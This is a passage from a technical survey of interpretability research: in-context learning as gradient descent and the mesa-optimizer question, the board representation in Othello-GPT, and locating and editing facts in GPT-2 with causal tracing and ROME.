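For the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), the query 3 and η = 0.4, one step of gradient descent from w = 0 gives w = (0.4/2)(2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 2, so the prediction is 2 × 3 = 6. Linear attention gives the scores 1 × 3 = 3 and 2 × 3 = 6, so the output is (0.4/2)(3 × 2 + 6 × 4) = 6. With softmax, the weights would sum to one, so the head could only return a value between 2 and 4.

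One step gives the right answer here only because the learning rate suits these inputs. If the second pair were (3, 6), the same rate would give w = 4 and a prediction of 12. With a lower rate, more layers help because each can perform another step of gradient descent. At η = 0.2, the first layer gets w = 1 and predicts 3 for the query. It can also subtract the model's predictions from the example outputs, leaving remainders of 1 and 2. A second layer does the same with these remainders and raises the query's prediction to 4.5, and a third raises it to 5.25, closer to the correct answer of 6. The layers change the data in the residual stream without changing the network's weights.

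In 2022, Garg and colleagues compared their 12-layer transformer with simple methods, including one that estimates w by multiplying each input by its output and averaging the products. The derivation shows that this method is one gradient step from zero at η = 1. It did far worse than the transformer, so the transformer was doing more than a single step at that rate.

### Matching the network's own weights

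A construction proves only that a transformer with specific weights can implement an algorithm. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) also points out that training might not find those weights.

To see whether it does, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on random problems, each with ten example pairs whose inputs had ten numbers, and compared it with a hand-built layer at the best learning rate. The two layers made almost identical predictions. They also failed in the same way on inputs larger than those in training, where a fixed learning rate overshoots, as it did with the pair (3, 6). After correcting for an arbitrary scale factor, the researchers could see by eye that the weights matched, and a layer whose weights were the average of the two performed as well as either. Because the weights match,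 the conclusion for this one layer applies to every input, including untested ones.

The match with gradient descent gets weaker as the networks become more realistic. Deeper linear networks did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer. Their behaviour fitted a faster variant that also transforms the inputs between steps. For a five-layer network, however, this fit required tuning ten extra numbers, and averaging the trained and hand-built weights now made performance worse. A single softmax attention head couldn't match a gradient step at all. Two such heads can approximate a step if the second subtracts an unwanted offset from the first, but the agreement was still worse than with linear attention.

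The construction also assumes that each input shares a token with its output, which is not the case in ordinary text. When the researchers put inputs and outputs in separate tokens, a two-layer network learned to match a single gradient step. Just before its performance jumped, the first layer's output became sensitive to the neighbouring token. The researchers took this as a sign that the first layer copies each output alongside its input and the second layer performs the gradient step. They had to use softmax in the first layer to train this network.

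### Networks trained to predict the next element

All three groups trained their networks to learn a function from a list of pairs, then tested them on that same task. Language models instead acquire the ability to learn from examples as a by-product of next-token prediction. In September 2023, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues used training closer to a language model's in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*. They trained transformers to predict the next element in sequences of vectors, where a fixed rule with some noise turned each vector into the next. In the simplest version the rule was a matrix, and each sequence had a different one, so a network could predict well only by inferring the matrix from the earlier vectors.

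The first layer in these networks learned to copy the previous vector to the current position. A linear probe could recover the 49th vector almost perfectly from the first layer's output at the 50th position. The previous-token head in the induction circuit does the same copying, but von Oswald and colleagues interpret it here as preparing training data for the later layers. Each position then holds an input (the previous vector) and a target (the current one), and the later layers can fit the rule to these pairs.

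The evidence about those later layers varies in quality. When the researchers supplied ready-made pairs to a single linear attention layer, next-element training gave it almost exactly the weights for one gradient step. In a six-layer linear network, they could replace the 3,200 numbers that describe each head with 16 and lose almost no performance. They found the resulting formula hard to read as an optimization algorithm, however, so they used probes instead. The probes recovered the coming vector more accurately in later layers and with more context, as one would expect if each layer improved the fit. But probes would give much the same results if some other algorithm built up the prediction gradually.

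For standard seven-layer transformers, with softmax and MLP layers, the main evidence is again the outputs. As sequences got longer, the transformers' error fell in almost the same way as the error of a hand-designed optimizer run for seven steps. The researchers had tuned that optimizer for accuracy, not for resemblance to the transformer. They also replaced the softmax attention in one layer at a time with a linear imitation. This made little difference from the second layer on if the vectors were large enough, which weakens the objection that the theory only applies to linear attention. The first layer needed softmax, as expected of a layer that copies.

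A full induction head and this optimizer therefore share a first step and differ in the second. The induction head finds similar earlier vectors and averages what came next, while the optimizer fits a rule. Close matches become rare when vectors have many dimensions, which hurts the induction head but not the fitted rule. Lookup works better on ordinary text, where the same tokens keep recurring exactly. Finding a previous-token head in a language model doesn't favor an optimizer over an induction head, because both need one. The researchers call their result a "concrete toy model" of mesa-optimization and say that their sequences are far from language.

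### Whether this is a mesa-optimizer

Von Oswald's group uses the term "mesa-optimizer" in both papers for what it found. The 2019 definition requires an internal search guided by an explicit objective. A deep network that takes one gradient step per layer arguably meets this definition, because it moves through a series of candidate rules, each of which fits the examples better than the last, and because Hubinger and colleagues count gradient descent as an optimizer when it trains a network.

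The evidence is best for a single layer, but the claim is weaker there. The layer adds up the earlier outputs, each multiplied by how similar its input is to the query. It never computes the squared error, and it doesn't have to form w as a separate quantity. von Oswald and colleagues acknowledge that one gradient step from zero is mathematically equivalent to kernel smoothing, an old statistical method that predicts from similar cases, although they argue that this reading fails for deeper networks. The same arithmetic can therefore be written as either one step of a search or a weighted lookup. A deeper network also has a fixed number of steps, so it can't continue until the fit is good.

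The layer's target comes from the prompt rather than from a standing objective. The layer in the worked example would also fit the pairs (1, −2) and (2, −4) and answer −6. The rule "fit the pairs in the prompt" stays constant, and in one case networks kept applying it where it was wrong. Von Oswald and colleagues trained networks on sequences, then gave them lists of separate input-output pairs. The networks improved with more examples but fell short of the best possible performance because the first layer joined every vector to its neighbour, including each output to the unrelated input after it. With n examples, this adds n − 1 false pairs to those the network fits.

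That is a small but real example of a learned criterion that differs from what the user wants. But the criterion only determines which numbers to fit, and does not rank states of the world. No one tested whether a criterion persists across very different tasks, and networks trained on one family of numerical problems could hardly have shown that.

### The dispute over pretrained language models

In December 2022, Dai and colleagues made the much bolder claim that examples in a prompt change the activations of GPT-style models trained only on text in much the same way as fine-tuning on those examples, which adjusts a model's own weights by gradient descent. This hypothesis differs from von Oswald's, in which the forward pass trains a small linear model that exists only in the activations.

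In *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison with a 1.3-billion-parameter model of the same kind and found problems with how Dai and colleagues had measured similarity. One measure rescales the activations before subtracting those produced without examples, so this shared starting point does not cancel out. Deutch and colleagues showed that two unrelated random changes can then have a similarity of 0.25. The trained model's average similarity was 0.187, which fell to 0.102 without the rescaling.

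Deutch and colleagues also ran the test on untrained networks, which cannot learn from examples. On the corrected measure of attention outputs, these networks scored at least as high as the trained model on four of five datasets, which they take as strong evidence against the claim. Results were more mixed on their second measure, which compares changes in where the heads attend. The trained model scored higher on three of the five datasets, in one case by 0.31 to 0.05.

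A more basic problem is that a layer in a forward pass can use only what earlier layers have computed, while in fine-tuning the change to a layer also depends on the layers after it. When Deutch and colleagues altered the fine-tuning so that each layer learned separately, the similarity rose on both corrected measures, but only to 0.167 and 0.336. They say a looser correspondence remains possible. Their argument about layers does not apply to von Oswald's construction, because each step there uses only what is already in the residual stream.

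Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, question both hypotheses. They point out that the existence of weights that implement gradient descent is little evidence that training on text produces such weights. At the size of LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, more than 99.99% of the entries in the hand-built layer's query and key matrices would be zero, and the real matrices are far less sparse. This difference does not rule out gradient descent, because the construction is not unique. A network that stored the same quantities along different directions in the residual stream could do the same computation with few zeros in those matrices.

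Their argument from order is more convincing. Gradient descent on a whole set of examples averages over them, so their order can't matter, but language models are known to give different answers when the examples in a prompt are reordered. Shen and colleagues confirmed this on LLaMA-7B with ten orderings of eight examples. This rules out an exact equivalence with ordinary gradient descent, but not every variant of von Oswald's construction, because in a language model no position can use information from later ones. If several layers each take a gradient step under that restriction, earlier examples are corrected using less data than later ones, so the result can depend on the order.

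Shen and colleagues also compared LLaMA-7B's responses to examples in the prompt with the effects of fine-tuning all or parts of the model. Prompting and fine-tuning changed the model's output probabilities differently, and the comparison varied with the dataset and the number of examples. The researchers conclude that the equivalence is "an open hypothesis". Their tests show that prompting and fine-tuning are not interchangeable, but cannot show whether some group of layers fits a small model of its own, since that would require looking for the fitted model inside the network.

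Researchers were still investigating the idea in October 2025, when *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) proposed that transformers "may learn to classify in-context by kernel gradient descent", which replaces the dot product with a more general measure of similarity. Yin and Steinhardt's function-vector heads are more direct evidence about pretrained language models, but they only show where the model encodes the task. The model could have worked out the task by gradient steps, by recognizing it from training, or in some other way.

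## The board representation in the Othello-playing model

Unlike a network that fits a rule to the numbers in its prompt, a planner needs some record of the current situation to work out what an action would change. In 2022 researchers disagreed about whether next-token predictors keep such a record. Some argued that these models only memorize surface statistics, a long list of correlations between tokens, and don't represent the process that produces the text. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Emergent World Representations* with a small transformer trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They found a representation of the board in its activations, although the network had never received a board as input.

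Li and colleagues describe two papers from 2021 that had found related evidence. Toshniwal and colleagues trained a language model on transcripts of chess games. It learned to predict legal moves with high accuracy, and its predictions suggested that it was tracking the pieces, but the researchers did not investigate how the network represented them. Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Jacob Andreas fine-tuned two language models on artificial language tasks and found that the activations encoded, at least weakly, the state of the situation described in the text.

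### Why the moves alone do not show the board

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. The game starts with white discs on D5 and E4 and black discs on D4 and E5 (letters stand for rows and numbers for columns). A move is legal only if the new disc traps at least one opposing disc in a horizontal, vertical or diagonal line between itself and another disc of the player's own colour. The trapped discs then change colour. Whoever has more discs at the end wins.

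Suppose a game begins C5, C6. Black's disc on C5 traps the white disc on D5 against E5 and turns it black. White's disc on C6 then traps the same disc diagonally against E4 and turns it white again. Neither change appears in the list of moves. Working out what is on a square after 30 moves therefore requires tracking the flips along every line that passes through it. The legal moves depend on the colours of the discs.

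Li and colleagues gave the network one token for each of the 60 squares where a player can place a disc. The tokens started out as random vectors, which contained no information that C4 is next to B4 or that there was a board.

### Learning to predict legal moves

The network, called Othello-GPT, has eight layers with eight attention heads each. The researchers trained one version on 20 million computer-generated games of random legal moves and another on about 110,000 championship games, in which experts were presumably trying to win. Both versions learned by next-token prediction, and neither received a reward for winning.

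On games held back from training, the network trained on random games chose an illegal move as its top prediction 0.01% of the time. The rate was 5.17% for the one trained on championship games and 93.29% for an untrained network.

Li and colleagues tested whether the network could have memorized its games. Black has four possible opening moves, so they removed every game that began with one of them, C5, and trained a new network on 20 million games from the other three quarters of the game tree. Its error rate on games it had never seen was 0.02%. Some positions in the withheld games can also arise from other openings, but the network receives only moves, not positions, so it could not have memorized these games.

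Predicting legal moves is still weak evidence that a network tracks the board. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) give an extreme counterexample in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. In their variant of Connect Four, players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000, and a move is legal unless the column is full. A program that ignores the game and picks columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Random guessing fails much more often in Othello, as the untrained network's error rate shows, but a network could still predict legal moves from partial information about the board. Finding out whether it does requires looking at its activations.

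### Reading the board from the activations

Li and colleagues trained probes to say whether each square was empty, black or white. They used linear probes and also nonlinear ones, which were small neural networks with one hidden layer. As a control, they trained the same probes on a network with random weights. These are the lowest error rates they found in any layer:

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
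|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random legal games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The linear probes did worse than their error rates suggest. Slightly more than half of the squares are empty on average, so always answering "empty" gives an error of about 47%. The list of moves also directly determines which squares are empty, since a disc never leaves the board. A probe that got every empty square right and guessed the colour of each disc at random would have an error of about 23.5%, so the linear probes found little beyond which squares were occupied.

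The nonlinear probes did find the colours. The probes' own capacity to learn can't fully explain this, because they did barely better than linear probes on the random network. Li and colleagues concluded that the trained network represents the board in an essentially nonlinear form.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that linear probes had performed poorly on the same random-game network because of the labels used to train them. Linear probes trained to classify each disc as "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with 75% for those trained to classify discs as black or white.

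A little algebra shows why the choice of labels matters so much. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let p be 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The disc's colour, with 1 for black and −1 for white, is then

colour = m × p.

A linear probe can read m directly if the network stores it along some direction. It can add multiples of m and p, but it can't multiply m by p. A nonlinear probe can approximate the product, which explains why Li and colleagues needed one. The network's encoding is arguably the more sensible of the two, because the rules are the same for both players, so a single legality test works for either when the discs are labelled "mine" and "yours".

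This result strengthens the case for a board representation, since a linear probe is too simple to work out flips from a list of moves. Researchers had missed this simple representation because they labelled the discs the way a person would. Someone looking for a hidden optimizer's plan or objective would also have to guess how the model represents it, without knowing whether one exists.

### Changing one disc

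Li and colleagues tested whether the network uses its board representation by changing the representation of a single disc and checking whether the predicted moves changed to match. For example, after Black opens with C5, the discs on C5, D4, D5 and E5 are black, the one on E4 is white, and White can legally play C4, C6 or E6. If the disc on D5 were white, C6 would be illegal and B5, D3 and F5 would become legal, while C4 and E6 would stay legal. A network that uses its board representation should therefore stop predicting C6 and start predicting B5, D3 and F5 when someone changes D5 to white in that representation.

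The edit works by gradient descent, but on the activations instead of the weights. Let x be the activations at the latest move, p(x) the probe's reading of the board and B′ the board with one disc changed. The researchers repeatedly replaced x with

x′ = x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x,

where L measures how far the reading is from B′ and α sets the size of the step. They kept going until the probe reported the new disc, and then let the network continue.

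Editing one layer was not enough. Later layers still had access to unaltered information about the earlier moves, and in one example the next layer changed the disc back. The researchers therefore repeated the edit in every layer from the fourth to the last. In that example, the network stopped reversing the change after a few layers.

Each edit was scored by comparing the legal moves on the altered board with the same number of the network's top predictions. Each illegal move among the predictions counted as an error, as did each legal move missing from them. Across 1,000 positions that can occur in real games, the network averaged 0.12 errors per position after the edit. Without the edit, its predictions averaged 2.68 errors when compared with the altered board.

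They then ran 1,000 further cases in which the altered board could never occur in a legal game. The D5 example is one of these, because Black's first move always flips a disc and leaves four black discs and one white, never three black and two white. The average was 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 without the edit. This test is stricter because the training games contain no such boards, so the edit could not have worked just by pushing the network into a state it enters for a familiar position. The network must combine the contents of individual squares in a way that works even for new combinations.

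An edit found by optimization may change more than the disc, because repeated gradient steps are good at finding ways to fool a classifier such as the probe. Nanda and colleagues replaced the optimization with a single addition per layer. To turn one of the opponent's discs into the player's own, they added the "mine" direction for that square to the residual stream. This gave an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the edit. They could also erase a disc by adding the "empty" direction, which gave 0.02 errors. Adding a fixed vector leaves much less room for unintended changes, so together the two sets of experiments are strong evidence that the network uses its record of the board.

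### How the network works out the board

Othello-GPT has to reconstruct the board from the whole list of moves in a few parallel steps. It cannot update the board after every move, as a person following the game would, because a game can last 60 moves and the network has eight layers. It also cannot compute a finished board at one move and reuse it at the same layer for the next, because each layer receives only what earlier layers have produced.

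Nanda and colleagues traced the simplest part of how the model computes the board, which is determining which squares are occupied. Attention heads in the first layer copy the tokens of earlier moves to the current position, where they mark the corresponding squares as occupied. After this layer's attention, a probe could tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy. Some heads attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's, which fits the "mine" and "yours" code. The activations also show which discs the latest move flipped.

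Working out who owns each disc is harder. A 2024 analysis concluded that the network probably does it with a "bag of heuristics", many separate rules that each cover a small part of the board. For example, one neuron in the second layer becomes active when a player has just taken A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4. It shifts the representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours", because the player who has just moved is the opponent of the one who moves next. This is often but not always right, and later layers have to correct the mistakes. A general procedure for flipping discs would also handle the same pattern elsewhere on the board, but this neuron does not.

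Many neurons in the later layers respond to arrangements of discs that make a particular move legal. Removing one of these neurons from the middle layers lowered the probability of its move by only about 1.5% on average, which suggests that the network adds up many small contributions. The analysis could not rule out that a more compact algorithm runs alongside these pattern-based rules.

Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves often appear in an earlier layer than the complete board, so the network does not always need the whole board to predict them. As the board fills up, it becomes more likely that every empty square is a legal move, so a shortcut could work. The board representation still affects predictions late in the game. Editing a disc in it changed them as expected, with an average of 0.11 errors, against 1.99 without the edit.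 The researchers suggest that the network has several circuits for the same task, or that early layers produce a rough estimate and later ones refine it using the board.

These findings fit the success with impossible boards, because a rule that depends on three or four squares works the same way whether or not the rest of the position could occur in a real game. The findings are also relevant to hidden optimizers, because Hubinger and colleagues expected training to favour a large collection of ready-made rules when a network has little time to compute.

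### Whether the network has learned the game

A network can represent the board accurately without having learned the structure of the game. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues proposed tests of that structure that use only the network's predictions. If different orders of moves lead to the same board, a network that has learned the game should allow the same continuations after each. If two boards differ, it should identify continuations that are legal on one but illegal on the other.

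Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to the two networks that Li and colleagues had trained. The random-game network scored 0.98 out of 1 for treating identical boards alike, and at least 0.99 on both measures of telling different boards apart. The championship network scored 0.00 for treating identical boards alike. They also let the networks generate games while replacing some of the chosen moves with other legal ones. When they replaced half of the moves at random, 99% of the random-game network's games remained legal throughout. For the championship network, replacing one move in ten reduced the proportion to 5%.

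The championship network's score of zero probably understates what it learned. The test counts a continuation as allowed if the network gives every move in it a probability above 1%, but a network that predicts expert play should give terrible moves a lower probability than that, even when they are legal. The order of moves can also reveal something about the players, so a network that predicts human play well might reasonably make different predictions after two move sequences that reach the same board. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model via Adversarial Sequences* (2026) criticizes such thresholds as sensitive and proposes a method without them. The result of the replacement test is harder to explain in these ways, because the network produced illegal games in that test.

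In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) ran a second, more demanding test of whether a network trained on Othello uses the board when it learns something new. They trained their own networks on 20 million games, then fine-tuned them on small sets of 100 examples. In each set, every board had a random label of 0 or 1, and different move orders that led to the same board had the same label. A network that represents the game in terms of boards should extend a label learned from one move order to others that reach the same board.

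Their transformer scored 0.703 for giving identical boards the same label, where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. A transformer that had never seen a game of Othello scored 0.708 after the same fine-tuning. The trained network was worse than the untrained one at keeping different boards apart, scoring 0.624 against 0.843. Learning to predict moves had therefore given the transformer no detectable tendency to rely on the board in a new task.

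The networks instead tended to treat two different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned networks of another type, called Mamba, to output the board itself, the boards often contained mistakes but still implied exactly the right legal moves. The researchers write that such a network recovers "enough of" the board to predict the next move.

The 2025 result is compatible with the interventions on Othello-GPT. A network can use a board representation to predict legal moves even if fine-tuning on 100 examples doesn't lead it to use that representation for another task. The test also covers only the first ten moves of a game and used different networks from the ones Li and colleagues trained. But the result limits what "world model" should mean here. A system that pursues a goal in unfamiliar circumstances needs a representation of the world that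 it can use for more than one task, and the test showed no sign of one in the transformer.

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. When trained on the full set of random games, all seven predicted an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time. Earlier training on ordinary text did not generally help and often slowed learning. Yuan and Søgaard then looked for a linear map to translate one model's activations into another's. After translation, the activations had similarities of roughly 70% to 97%, which they take as stronger evidence for a board representation than the earlier probes.

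The similarity between models is weaker evidence than the interventions. Two models may resemble each other because both represent the board, or because both have learned the same shortcuts and which squares are neighbours. The models in this comparison had trained on only 20,000 games each and did not yet share a reliable grasp of the rules. In the random-game setting, between 24% and 38% of their top predictions were still illegal.

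### A board without a goal

The first two of the four questions about hidden optimizers have unusually clear answers for the random-game network. The network contains information about the board and uses it. This is evidence against the view that next-token prediction can only produce surface statistics. It also means that a network can acquire one of the things a planner needs without anyone deliberately training it to.

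The Othello-playing model was trained on games of random moves, so it could predict them well by spreading the probability over the legal moves. That requires tracking where the discs are now, but planning for the opponent's reply or the final score would not help. Favouring strong moves would make its predictions worse, because weak moves were just as likely to come next.

The network in a sense considers alternatives, since it scores each of the 60 squares. But the score reflects whether a move is legal, not what would follow from it, so this is no more a search than an image classifier's scoring of labels. Representing the board doesn't give the network an aim either, because a player would need to know where the discs are whether they were trying to win, trying to lose or moving at random.

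Conversely, a network can produce what look like plans without a coherent picture of the world. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on turn-by-turn directions along the shortest routes between points in Manhattan. Given a new start and destination, it produced the true shortest route 97% of the time. But it scored only 0.10 on their test of whether it treated identical situations alike. When they replaced one turn in ten with another legal turn, only 8% of its routes were still valid. A system that planned routes using a map could have planned again from the new street.

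The championship network is a better place to look for planning because experts think ahead, and training a network to predict their moves might reward it for doing the same. To make latent saliency maps for both networks, Li and colleagues edited the representation of one square at a time and recorded how much the probability of the top move fell. The squares that mattered in the random-game network were almost always just those that made the move legal, while many other squares also mattered in the championship network.

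Looking ahead would produce this result, but so would simple rules of thumb. Corners are valuable in Othello because a disc there can never be flipped, so players often avoid squares next to an empty corner. The network's prediction would depend on the state of the corner whether it had learned this as a rule or simulated the opponent taking the corner in reply. The maps show which squares affect the prediction, but not how the network computes the prediction from them.

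The probe results are also less reliable for this network, since even the best probe misread 9.4% of its squares. Because the network predicts experts' moves, it has to predict their mistakes too, so any look-ahead it did would serve to imitate the players, not necessarily to win. To show that it looks ahead, researchers would have to find a representation of a later move or position and show that changing it changes the move the network predicts now. Later research did this in a network trained to play chess well.

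## Where GPT stores facts and how they were edited

The board represented inside Othello-GPT changes with every move, but a language model also needs knowledge that stays the same from one text to the next, such as which city a building is in. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, first released in February 2022, Meng, Bau and colleagues investigated where GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, stores such knowledge. For example, GPT completes the prompt "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Seattle". The researchers looked for the activations that this answer depends on, then changed the weights of a single layer to make the model give a different answer.

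### Three runs on one sentence

Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching that compares three runs of the model:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally, and the researchers record every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for the subject's tokens, "The Space Needle", before the first layer. The model still receives "is located in the city of" but has lost much of the information about what is located there, so "Seattle" becomes less likely.
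3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but set one activation back to its value from the clean run. The later layers then compute as usual.

Write P for the probability of the right answer in the clean run, P* for its probability in the corrupted run and P*(h) for its probability when the researchers restore the activation h. Then

total effect = P − P*,

indirect effect of h = P*(h) − P*.

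An activation with a large indirect effect carries enough information about the subject to restore much of the correct answer's probability, even though the subject's tokens are still scrambled.

Meng and colleagues averaged these effects over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL knew. The noise reduced the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to about 8.5%, a total effect of 18.6 percentage points. Unsurprisingly, restoring the residual stream had a strong effect in late layers at the last token of the prompt, just before the model predicts the answer. They also discovered an effect in the middle layers at the last token of the subject ("Needle"), where restoring a single layer recovered up to 8.7 points on average.

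To find out which components were responsible, the researchers restored the outputs of MLP layers and attention layers separately. At the subject's last token, the MLP layers recovered up to 6.6 points and the attention layers only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt. The researchers also restored an early state at the subject's last token but kept the MLP layers there corrupted. The early state then lost its effect, so it had been working through the MLP layers above it.

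The 6.6 points are the result of restoring the MLP outputs of ten consecutive layers at once. The researchers used blocks because restoring one MLP output at a time had almost no effect, so these figures do not single out one layer. The pattern also varies between facts. For "Windows Media Player", the token "Windows" triggered the recall of the manufacturer, rather than the last word of the name.

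Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle MLP layers take in a representation of the subject and add the subject's properties to the residual stream, and that attention heads in later layers copy the relevant property to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact equally well.

### MLP layers as key-value memories

This proposal builds on an earlier account of what MLP layers do. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, started from the layer's formula. Leaving out constant terms, an MLP layer turns an input vector x into

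Σ f(x · kᵢ) vᵢ,

where f sets negative numbers to zero (some models use a smoother function). Each neuron i has a key kᵢ, which determines the inputs it responds to, and a value vᵢ, which it adds to the output in proportion to its response. Training fixes these keys and values, whereas an attention head computes its keys and values from the text it is reading.

Geva and colleagues credit a 2019 paper by Sukhbaatar and colleagues with the analogy to a memory, and *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) traces it to the original 2017 transformer paper. In their 2020 study, Geva and colleagues added to this by examining what the memories contain. They used a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons in each MLP layer, trained on Wikipedia text. For each of 160 randomly chosen keys, they collected the 25 training passages that activated it most and asked graduate students to look for patterns.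 The students found at least one pattern for every key. Keys in the lower layers mostly responded to surface features, such as a passage ending in the word "substitutes", while keys in the upper layers responded more to meaning. One upper-layer key, for example, responded to passages about television shows.

The evidence about the values was weaker. The researchers converted each value into a ranking of possible next tokens and checked whether the top token was the one that followed the passage that most activated the corresponding key. This almost never happened in the lower layers and happened up to 3.5% of the time in the upper layers. That is far above the 0.0004% expected by chance, but most memories still had no such simple interpretation. The memories also work in combination. A typical input activated hundreds of them in each layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction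 differed from the top prediction of every memory in it.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how an MLP layer could store a fact through one large weight connecting a "Golden Gate Bridge" neuron to an "in San Francisco" neuron. This example is simplified, because real models represent far more features than they have neurons, so they spread each feature over many neurons.

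### Rewriting one association

Meng and colleagues treated the whole pattern of neuron activity in an MLP layer as the key, instead of looking at one neuron at a time. The layer's second weight matrix, W, then maps each key k to a value Wk. To change a fact, they looked for a new matrix W′ that gives a chosen value v for one key and disturbs the values of all the other stored keys as little as possible, measured by total squared error. The solution is

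W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, with Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk).

The matrix C describes how the stored keys are distributed, and the researchers estimated it from Wikipedia text. Multiplying W′ by k gives the new value v, because the second term adds exactly v − Wk, the difference between the new value and the old one. The added matrix is the product of one column and one row, called a rank-one matrix, so the researchers named the method Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME.

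A two-dimensional case shows the arithmetic. Let W and C both be the identity matrix, so that the stored value for each key is the key itself. Take k = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1). The old value is Wk = (1, 0), so Λ = (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1), and

W′ = [1 0; 0 1] + [−1 0; 1 0] = [0 0; 1 1],

with a semicolon between the rows. The key (1, 0) now gives (0, 1), as intended. The key (0, 1) still gives (0, 1), because it has no overlap with the edited key.

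If a key overlaps with the edited one, its output changes in proportion to the overlap. The key (0.6, 0.8) gave (0.6, 0.8) before the edit and gives (0, 1.4) after it. So if two subjects have similar keys, an edit to one will also change the output for the other. The formula keeps the total damage small but does not guarantee that any particular fact stays intact.

In the real model, the researchers obtained k by placing the subject after 50 random snippets of text and averaging the neuron activity at the subject's last token. They found v by using gradient descent to search for a layer output that makes the model predict the new answer, for example "Paris" for the Space Needle. A second term in the search penalized changes to how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that it would still treat the Space Needle as the same kind of thing. ROME writes in a vector strong enough to produce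 a different answer without ever reading the old fact out of the weights, which affects what a successful edit proves.

### Testing the edits

An edit that works only for one exact sentence would show little about how the model stores knowledge, and an edit that moved every landmark to Paris would be no better. The researchers built a dataset of 21,919 false statements, called CounterFact, to test for both failures. For each statement they checked whether the model now preferred the false answer, whether it did so when they reworded the prompt, and whether it still preferred the true answer for similar subjects, such as other buildings in Seattle. These are results for GPT-2 XL:

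| Method | False answer preferred, original wording | False answer preferred, reworded | True answer preferred for similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Ordinary fine-tuning changed many facts it should have left alone, and the restricted version often failed when the prompt was reworded. ROME did well on both tests. After it changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL described him as collaborating with a physician and credited him with inventing the first vaccine, but it still placed another physicist, Robert Millikan, in the same field as before. When the researchers tried ROME at different layers and positions, it worked best on average in the middle layers at the subject's last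 token. They took this to confirm the causal tracing results.

Rewording a prompt is a weak test of generalization, however, because every version still contains the subject's name. Meng and colleagues note that edits work in only one direction. Editing the Space Needle's location in the model does not change which landmark the model outputs when prompted about Seattle.

*But is it really in Rome?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tested such edits further, mostly with GPT-2. After an edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model wrote about the tower as if it stood there. But when a prompt was about Rome's sights and didn't name the tower, the model mentioned the Colosseum, and a prompt about Paris could still produce the Eiffel Tower. An edit that changed the actress Danielle Darrieux's native language to English had no effect when the prompt identified her by one of her films. Edits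 could also change answers about other subjects. In an example the post takes from a hackathon project, a model edited to put the Louvre in Rome completed "Louvre is cool. Barack Obama is from" with "Rome".

These failures suggest that GPT-2 has no single record of the tower's location that every relevant computation uses. The edit changes what the model retrieves in response to one name, but what it retrieves in response to "Paris" or "Rome" comes from elsewhere.

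### Does the traced location matter?

Tracing and editing agreed on average over many facts. If tracing finds where a model stores a particular fact, it should also predict where to edit that fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this for 652 facts in GPT-J, which has 28 layers and 6 billion parameters. At layer 6, where ROME edits are usually made in this model, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit, with a correlation of −0.13. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero.

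The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in how well edits worked. Adding the tracing effect for each fact raised this to 94.8%. Many facts traced to layers well outside the range normally edited, yet edits within that range changed them.

Part of this result could reflect how easy the task was. At every layer tested except the last, ROME achieved on average more than 96% of the possible increase in the new answer's probability, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across these conditions, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average. That left much more for tracing to explain, yet it added at most 3.2 percentage points. It added the most in an artificial task where the editor had to make the model give the right answer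 despite a noisy subject, as in causal tracing itself.

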